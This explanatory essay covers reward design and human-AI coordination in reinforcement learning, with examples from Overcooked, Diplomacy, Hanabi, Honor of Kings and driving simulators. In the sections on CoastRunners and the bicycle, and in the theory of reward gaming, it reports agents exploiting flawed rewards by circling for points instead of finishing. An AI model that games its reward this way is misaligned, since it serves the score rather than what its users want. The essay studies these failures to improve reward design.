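Suppose an untrained agent keeps left 60% of the time. When it plays with a copy of itself, keeping left scores 0.6 on average and keeping right scores 0.4. Training makes the agent keep left more often, which raises the average score for keeping left, until it always keeps left and scores 1 in every game with itself. A second agent that happens to start at 40% learns to always keep right and also scores 1 with itself, but the two agents score 0 together. More self-play cannot help, because both already have a perfect score.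 The right choice depends on what other people do, and the reward contains no information about that. Real games contain many such choices. With ten independent choices, two separately trained agents would agree on all of them in about one of every 1,024 pairings.

In a competitive game, a program can safely assume that the other player is perfect, because the assumption is pessimistic. In a cooperative game, the same assumption is optimistic and therefore risky. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games. In the competitive one, the program chooses a branch where it will get at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its human opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, it chooses a branch where it and a perfect partner would each earn 8, but the human partner blunders and both get 1.

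### People as judges, examples or part of the environment

Information about people can enter training in three ways, only the first of which is human feedback. People can be **judges** who compare pieces of behaviour, as in RLHF, and their judgements supply the reward. They can provide **examples** of play for the agent to stay close to while it maximises a programmed reward. Or they can be part of the agent's **environment**, as opponents or partners who affect which actions earn reward but not what the reward is for.

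Steven Byrnes illustrates this last role with an imaginary version of AlphaZero that learns Go entirely from games against paid online workers, ranging from beginners to experts, instead of from self-play. It still earns its reward by winning. The workers influence what it learns because it learns to exploit the weaknesses in their play, possibly with strategies that would never have occurred to them. It doesn't imitate them, take their advice or try to please them.

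The workers would have trouble getting the program to play cautiously if they wanted it to. A rater in RLHF could prefer the more cautious of two games. An opponent would have to wait for a cautious move and then lose on purpose, which teaches the program nothing if it was already certain to win. It is also unclear how an opponent could reward a cautious style that extends over many moves. Training with people therefore doesn't by itself make a system do what people want. It works better in a cooperative game, where the programmed reward already gives the agent a reason to help its partner succeed.

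### Overcooked: a simulated human partner

Carroll and colleagues tested the value of such a partner in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

The researchers trained three agents with the same goal of delivering soup. One learned by self-play and another with a population of artificial partners. The third spent the later part of its training with a model that imitated human players. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, then used half the games to build this model and the other half to build a separate model for testing.

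Sixty online workers then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant.

In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was busy filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

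The human model was crude and sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made it take a random action whenever it stayed in one place too long. Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that this erratic behaviour helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. They don't rule it out, but training with a varied population should have had the same benefit and did not. The advantage was also smaller with real people than with the test model. People learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, so the human players bore part of the burden of bad coordination.

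### Diplomacy: staying close to human play

The board game Diplomacy has an exact score but also requires alliances. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their moves at the same time. A unit often needs another player's support to advance, and the support order must match the move exactly. When a game ends in a draw, a common rule divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each player holds. If three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centres, the squares are 256, 144 and 36, and their scores are about 59%, 33% and 8%.

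In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without conversation, using self-play and no human data. In a two-player variant, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, where an equal share would be 14.3%, it scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games.

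A lone SearchBot scored just 1.1% against six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply weak. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly together, with one copy of either scoring between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other. Self-play seems to have led each version to a different set of conventions, as in the corridor. This problem doesn't arise in every game with more than two players. Self-play produced superhuman play in six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

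The next agent, Diplodocus, still learned by self-play but paid a penalty for departing from human play. It maximised

U = u − λ · D(π‖τ)

where u is the expected game score, π is the agent's policy and τ is a policy that imitates people. D measures how far π is from τ and is 0 when they are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' moves are fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

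Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, while the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays B about 15% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.01, it plays B about 94% of the time. Diplodocus used a range of λ values to predict the other players, some of whom stick to habit more than others. It chose its own moves with a very low λ, so it could expect others to follow human conventions and still play more strongly than they did.

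Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games, each with six human players and one program. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants that played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. But three expert players, who judged the games without knowing which program was which, each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

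Starting from human examples was not enough to match Diplodocus, whose two versions scored 29% and 28% in games against a mixed group of programs. An agent that started from human play but trained without the penalty scored 15%, little better than DORA's 13%, and it got worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

An agent that negotiates in English needs human examples, because playing only against itself would not teach it the language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an agent that negotiates with the other players in writing. Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages in human games, and its self-play used a similar penalty for unusual moves. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, who did not know that they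 were playing a program. Both Cicero and Diplodocus learned from human examples without needing anyone to rate their play.

### Can an agent coordinate without human data?

One reply is that a better training method can avoid arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which is best for an agent playing with its copy. But strangers who each choose among those nine at random match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. They get 0.9 if both choose the tenth lever, which stands out because its reward is different.

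Their method, other-play, finds such choices by randomly relabelling the game's interchangeable parts. In Hanabi, one partner's "blue" may be the other's "red" during training, so a secret meaning for blue hints stops working. Adding other-play raised the average score of separately trained Hanabi agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting whether a card was playable.

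The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. This large gain required no human data, but the score was still well below the maximum of 25. Hu and colleagues reported scores but not the players' opinions of the agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people considered agents with hand-written rules better teammates, even though learned agents scored slightly higher.

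A larger experiment by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, partly changed that picture. In it, 241 people played four games of Hanabi with each of two agents. The other-play agent had the best average score with unfamiliar AI partners, yet people rated it low as a teammate. They gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which also uses no human data. Agents trained with the basic version of this method act only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, without assuming any private code.

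The team's score correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). People particularly disliked moves that looked like obvious blunders. In 43% of the cases where participants flagged an agent's decision to play a card as questionable, the card was already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues had hoped to find a measure that could replace human opinion as a programmed reward, but none of their candidates strongly predicted the ratings. Since they found no such formula even for Hanabi, they doubt that a general-purpose one exists for less restricted tasks.

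Success may also depend on which people the agent meets. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) built simulated partners from more than 100,000 games by online players who share an elaborate system of Hanabi conventions. It tested several approaches, including off-belief learning, population training and the language model DeepSeek-R1, and found that current methods have serious difficulty with these partners. An agent that takes every hint literally may suit casual players but miss much of what players who use these conventions mean.

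Training on varied conventions has helped an agent play Overcooked with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the game's ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner.

These methods reduce the need for human data but can't remove it. Other-play finds the 0.9 lever because that lever differs from the rest. The corridor has no such option, so an agent cannot work out from the rules which side people use. It could learn this by watching one person walk past, but not through any amount of self-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents on games that combine the two cases, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

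### Honor of Kings: what the players want

So far the score has fairly represented the team's aim, but a player may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person in Overcooked who prefers to cook tomato soup although onion soup scores more points. An agent trained with a varied population of partners adds onions anyway, which ruins the order. Human data about conventions would not fix this if the agent's reward still counted only points.

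Researchers at the games company Tencent changed the reward for an agent that plays *Honor of Kings*, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high rating for their own performance received more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in the action, have memorable moments and collect resources. The researchers wrote rewards for these four goals and used them to retrain the agent, which had previously learned only to win.

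Simply adding the new rewards to the old one made the agent follow its human teammate throughout the game, and its win rate in simulated matches dropped sharply. Gao and colleagues explain that the agent received credit for things the player would have achieved alone. They therefore estimated how well a player would do with the original agent and rewarded only improvements on that baseline. For example, if a player who would normally collect 5 units of resources collects 6 because the agent leaves them a monster, the agent gets credit for the 1 extra unit. It gets no credit for standing nearby while the player collects the usual 5.

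An imitation model played the human's part during training. The same 30 people then tested the result, without knowing which agent they had.

| Players and agent | Win rate | Performance rating | Memorable moments | Participation | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, original agent | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.3 |
| Top 1%, retrained agent | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 6.28 |
| Top 30%, original agent | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 4.98 |
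| Top 30%, retrained agent | 30% | 9.1 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 5.8 |

The players did better on all four of their own goals, won somewhat less often and preferred the retrained agent overall. Each person played 20 matches, so if these were split evenly, each win rate is based on 150 games and a drop of four or five points could be due to chance. The win rate also fell slightly in the simulated matches, which had 10,000 games per agent, and this suggests that the drop is real but small.

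This result supports the thesis that defining the reward is difficult. The original reward measured winning perfectly, but winning was only part of what the players wanted. To fix this, people said which goals mattered, and programmers turned those goals into code instead of using RLHF. That worked because the game already tracked things like resources and performance.

### Maia: human behaviour as the aim

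The chess program Maia is designed to play like people of a given rating, mistakes included, rather than to win. This could make it a more natural practice partner than a superhuman engine. Its developers trained separate versions on online games by players of different strengths, and each version learned to predict the move such a player would make. A version for weaker players should therefore miss some of the tactics those players miss. A reward for winning would train those mistakes away, and the rules of chess don't specify which ones to keep, so the standard of success has to come from records of human play.

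Even so, a programmed reward can help with imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues, in their Diplodocus work, note that programs trained only to copy people often play worse than those people in chess, Go and Diplomacy. In many games, a program predicts human play better if it also searches for good moves, with a penalty for straying from the imitation policy. People are trying to win, and a model that only copies their moves can miss the calculation behind them.

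## Boat races, bicycles and cars: rewards written by hand

In the video game *CoastRunners*, players race boats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that received this score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

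By Ng's test for helicopter landings, the reward is at fault. If circling the lagoon scores higher than finishing the race, the algorithm did its job. OpenAI's researchers had used the game's own score rather than writing their own formula, and they assumed that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the game's makers had designed the score for people, who already know that the point of a race is to finish it.

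OpenAI suggested several remedies, two of which rely on people. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to complete the course, or people could rate its attempts. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that a neural network that infers the reward may give high scores to behaviour that serves no sensible goal, the objection Karpathy later raised against RLHF.

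A simpler remedy would be to give a reward of 1 for winning the race and 0 for anything else, so that circling in the lagoon earns nothing. But this reward is sparse, like the one for escaping the twenty-turn maze, and an untrained agent might never earn it.

### Paying a cyclist for progress

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time. An untrained agent falls off long before it gets near the goal, so they gave it smaller rewards along the way. This technique, called *reward shaping*, is borrowed from behavioural psychology.

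In their first attempts, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

The agent can earn more by riding in circles than by riding to the goal. Suppose it earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it turns back. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points. Riding 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points and leaves the bicycle where it started. A hundred of these loops earn as much as the direct ride, and the agent can then keep looping to earn more.

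Subtracting 1 point for every metre lost would remove the net gain from this loop. But a designer also wants to know that no other loophole remains, and cannot check every possible route.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Klassen's slides take their title from the paper that solved this problem. In Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

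F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, riding from 100 metres away to 90 metres away adds −90 − (−100) = 10 points. Riding back adds −100 − (−90) = −10 points, so the loop earns 0. Potential works like height on a hillside, where a walk that ends at its starting point gains no height overall, whatever route it takes.

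To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over a whole ride through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting the later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel, as do the terms for Φ(s₂) and every later potential. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent is in s₀ before it has chosen anything, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from the best policy to all the others. Potential-based shaping preserves the entire ranking of behaviours that share the same starting conditions.

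Discounting changes the points for each step but not the conclusion. If each 10-metre stretch is one step and γ is 0.99, a cyclist who starts 100 metres from the goal gains 10.9 points by riding one step toward it and loses 9 by riding back. With the second step discounted, the loop earns 10.9 − 0.99 × 9 = 1.99 points. A cyclist who stands still for two steps also earns 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 points, so the loop has no advantage over doing nothing.

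In tasks that end, the sum also includes the potential of the final state, so with γ = 1 a cyclist who falls off 10 metres nearer the goal would keep 10 extra points. Giving every final state a potential of 0 removes these extra points.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward that does not come from a potential can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The only exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. They traced well-known shaping "bugs" to extra rewards that did not come from a potential, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

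The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that an agent will find that policy quickly, or at all. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. For the bicycle, the shaping amounts to an initial guess that places nearer the goal are worth more. Sutton and Barto's advice to leave the reward alone and supply a good initial guess at the value function therefore has the same effect as potential-based shaping.

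Safe shaping also needs a true reward to which the shaping reward can be added. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in *CoastRunners* as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it did not come from a potential. By OpenAI's account, however, the game's score was the whole reward and gave nothing for progress around the course. Replacing the target points with potential-based ones would have stopped the circling, but every route would then have had the same return, so the agent would have had no reason to race without a separate reward for finishing.

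### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Most of the work in designing a reward for driving is deciding what matters. A good drive makes progress, avoids collisions, obeys the law, saves fuel and keeps passengers comfortable. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may each weigh these goals differently. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. It studies ten of them in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them, and proposes eight checks that designers can run on a reward function.

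| Check | What the designer asks | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Order of preference | If people agree that one trip is better, does it score higher? | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before parking scores higher? | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
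| Loopholes | Does observed bad behaviour earn more reward? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something important, such as comfort? | No count |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome, such as crash damage and repair costs? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent drove well? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
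| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the reward, the discount rate, the time step or the rules for ending a trip? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

The shaping terms encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a penalty for fuel use, which also discourages hard acceleration even when that would prevent a collision. People care about fuel itself, so with the right weights, using more of it to avoid a crash improves the total reward. Nobody cares about lane changes for their own sake, and an agent can collect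 more reward for avoiding them while driving worse. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the reward functions contained enough information for the calculation, and seven of them gave the car that crashed a higher return. This can easily happen when a reward function gives points for distance. If a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 20 for a crash, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while the parked car earns 0.

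The two remaining functions ranked this pair correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 10 and staying parked earns 0. For a driver who crashes on a fraction q of trips, the expected return is

10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

The expected return falls to 0 when q is 0.5. A driver who crashes on 49% of trips has an expected return of 0.2, and so scores higher under this reward than one who never leaves the parking space, even though the reward ranks the three outcomes in the right order.

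Knox and colleagues convert the break-even point into kilometres per crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, one completed trip per crash comes to 15 kilometres per crash. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, according to *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). To make that the break-even point, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 points to about 829,000. None of the nine published reward functions came close to human standards. Even under the strictest, a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still break even, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine was for a racing game, to which road safety standards don't apply.

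The designers kept crash penalties small because an agent that has only begun to learn crashes constantly. If it loses 829,000 points per crash, it may learn never to move, since staying still scores better than driving badly. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the current agent drives. They suggest starting with a reasonably competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

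The cars in these papers may all have learned to drive better than their rewards required. The checks cover only the reward, and a lenient reward can still produce a careful driver if careful driving is also the best way to reach the destination. However, most of the eight papers with shaping evaluated their cars by some measure other than the return, so a reader can't tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a lenient reward.

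### Thirty experts and a very small world

All eight teams had designed their rewards by trial and error. This method removes obvious loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones, but it may also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm and training time the designers happened to use. The practice is also common outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

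They then watched 30 people design a reward. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for a task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for it to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

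A very simple reward matches this aim exactly, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every step with it. All the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping, usually by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty. The best policy was still correct under 83% of the final rewards when food and water were close together, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

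One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and gave it 1 point. Being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry −0.35, and being both −1. Under these numbers the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of situations sounds reasonable. To see roughly why, suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent eats ten times before it becomes thirsty again.

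- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- Ten meals: 10 × 1 = 10
- Nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1 = −9

The round trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, while standing at the water for the same number of steps earns 8.4. The participant had judged each situation by itself, but the algorithm added the rewards up over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

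They also tested for overfitting by training three standard algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had made an earlier attempt that did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant rejected a reward with which a standard algorithm had about 138,000 steps without hunger during training, out of a possible million, and submitted one with which it had about 1,000.

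Larger simulations without human participants gave a similar result. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from them, then changed the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. So if researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then test another algorithm on the same reward, the second may do worse only because the reward wasn't tuned for it.

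The experiment used one toy task and a one-hour session, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects. Still, people with relevant training often went wrong even in a world this small, mostly by adding to a reward that needed no additions. The result supports the thesis that defining rewards is hard, although the aim here was easy to define and the participants mostly failed at helping the agent learn.

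### Checking a reward against human rankings

Muslimani and colleagues used the same small world to test a possible aid for designers. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, and a program compares this ranking with the one the reward produces. The result, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement. When there are no ties, it is

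(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

In their driving example, the reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option, driving with a 10% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked to the risky drive but agree with the rest of the order. The two rankings then agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

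Eleven practitioners then repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They could all see an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. With only the ranking and the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. They also found the task less demanding. The "expert" was the known task measure, so the ranking contained no human mistakes, and the participants chose between ready-made rewards instead of writing their own. Muslimani and colleagues also point out that somebody has to spend time producing the ranking.

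This method uses human comparisons to help design a programmed reward. The agent trains on that reward and never on the person's judgements, so it cannot exploit errors in them. However, the safeguard covers only the behaviour that the person ranked, and a ranking of ordinary boat races would probably not have included the lagoon.

### What a reward cannot express

Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that no ordinary reward can express certain tasks. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and the agent maximises the sum. Booth and colleagues also note that rewards of this form can't capture every measure of performance.

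Suppose a car must pass two traffic islands on the same side, either both on the left or both on the right. Between the islands the road narrows to a single lane, so the car's position no longer shows which side of the first island it took. The designer wants the two same-side routes to be equally good and both mixed routes to be worse.

Let L and R be the rewards for passing the second island on the left and on the right. For a car that went left at the first island, left–left must earn more than left–right, so L must be greater than R. For a car that went right, right–right must earn more than right–left, so R must be greater than L. These conditions can't both hold, and the reward at the first island doesn't help because it is the same for both routes in each comparison.

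The designer can solve this problem by adding memory to the state. If the state includes which side the car took at the first island, the designer can reward it for taking that side again. The limit therefore comes from the reward and the state together. Using human raters instead of a programmer would not remove it, because a reward model that scores each step separately would lead to the same contradiction.

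Two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. A designer would like a proxy to have this relation to the true aim. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so useless as a guide. The trivial exception is a pair that ranks all policies identically, such as a reward with and without potential-based shaping. More useful pairs exist if the agent can choose only among a limited set of policies. The theorem doesn't cover how much damage a proxy will do, and a lightly trained agent may never find the policies that exploit it.

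### Cars that learn from each other

The strongest evidence that driving rewards need not be hard to design comes from self-play. In 2025 Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where one neural network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on shared roads. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days and was trained without any human driving data. It then beat the best previous system on each of three established driving benchmarks, although those systems had been built for that particular benchmark. On one of the benchmarks it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers themselves judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

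Their reward has nine terms, though they call it "minimalistic". The agent earns points for reaching its goals, keeping its lane and making progress. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable movements, reversing, running red lights and taking time. Several of these terms are shaping in Knox and colleagues' sense. For example, the researchers say that the term for forward progress speeds up early training.

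The researchers drew the reward weights at random for each simulated road user, rather than searching for one correct set, and gave the network those weights as input. Some agents were therefore penalised heavily for running red lights and others hardly at all, and a few would drive against the traffic. Agents could not see each other's weights, so each had to learn to cope with all of these behaviours. The weights do not have to be settled before training, but somebody has to choose them when the system drives. With settings that put safety first, the simulated cars covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with a human average of 829,000 kilometres between reported crashes. However, the simulated cars shared the road only with copies of the same policy, all also set to be safe.

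Even this reward depended on the simulator's design. Discounting makes earlier rewards worth more, so an agent can gain by running a red light to reach its goal sooner. The researchers kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training and switched off the time penalty for stationary vehicles. The benchmarks also defined good driving differently. One penalised running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car, while another ignored red lights and penalised hard braking. All tests were in simulation, and the system received other road users' positions directly instead of recognising them from camera images.

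In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) object to the nine terms, arguing that adding terms until cars behave is laborious and brittle. The objection is notable because Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers. The 2026 paper's reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It omits driving conventions, so an agent could in principle arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. To teach these conventions, the team trained a small network to imitate recorded human driving and penalised the self-play agent for departing from it, much as Diplodocus was penalised for unusual moves in Diplomacy.

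The researchers tested the cars in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, in which the other road users moved as they had in reality. They also tested a system that learned mainly by imitation.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
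| Self-play with imitation penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

A penalty based on half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the share of trips completed safely hardly changed because more cars left the road. The penalty had a clearer effect on how the cars drove, as they kept longer distances and gave way more often at junctions. About 2% of their at-fault collisions involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for plain self-play.

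The +1 and −1 have the same proportions as the 10 and −10 in the parking example, so this reward would also favour a driver who crashes on 49% of trips over one who stays parked. The cars crashed far less often than that because they could usually reach the goal without colliding, but the proportions matter when the two aims conflict. Plain self-play took an average of 38 steps to finish a scene, 2.6 seconds less than the 64 steps taken by the version with human data. With a discount rate of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. An agent that would otherwise arrive safely could accept a crash risk of up to about 11% to save those 2.6 seconds. A larger crash penalty or a reward that lost value more slowly would lower the risk it could accept. Cornelisse and colleagues left the reward as it was and relied on the human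 examples to slow the cars down.

*SPACeR* (2025) gives human data a larger role by using a large model of human driving to supply part of the reward during self-play, so that cars get more reward for behaving as people typically do. In both systems, people contribute examples but don't rate the cars' driving.

These experiments suggest that a very short reward can be enough for driving in simulation if the car gets vast simulated experience and learns driving conventions from human examples. They don't yet show how such cars would behave around real people. The recorded road users in Cornelisse and colleagues' tests can't react, and some drive into the test car from behind. With the imitation penalty, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 most difficult scenes. In some of these scenes, avoiding contact was almost physically impossible, and the researchers consider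 it an open question how to test for collisions fairly.

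## The simulated backflip: a goal people recognise but struggle to program

Hopper is a simulated robot with a single jointed leg, which researchers usually reward for hopping forwards. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught it to do backflips instead, without writing a formula for a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

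*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, uses a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg as motivating examples. Nobody knows how to describe either job well with a formula based on the robot's sensor readings. Imitation doesn't help with a backflip either, because a person can't demonstrate one with Hopper's body. Developers later used the paper's basic method to train chat assistants.

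The backflip is consistent with the thesis that human feedback is a fallback. If the thesis is right, feedback should also do worse than a good programmed score where one exists, and the team tested this on robot tasks and Atari video games.

### From pairs of clips to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the simulation, at first at random. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
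2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two can't be compared.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices made so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for its individual moments.

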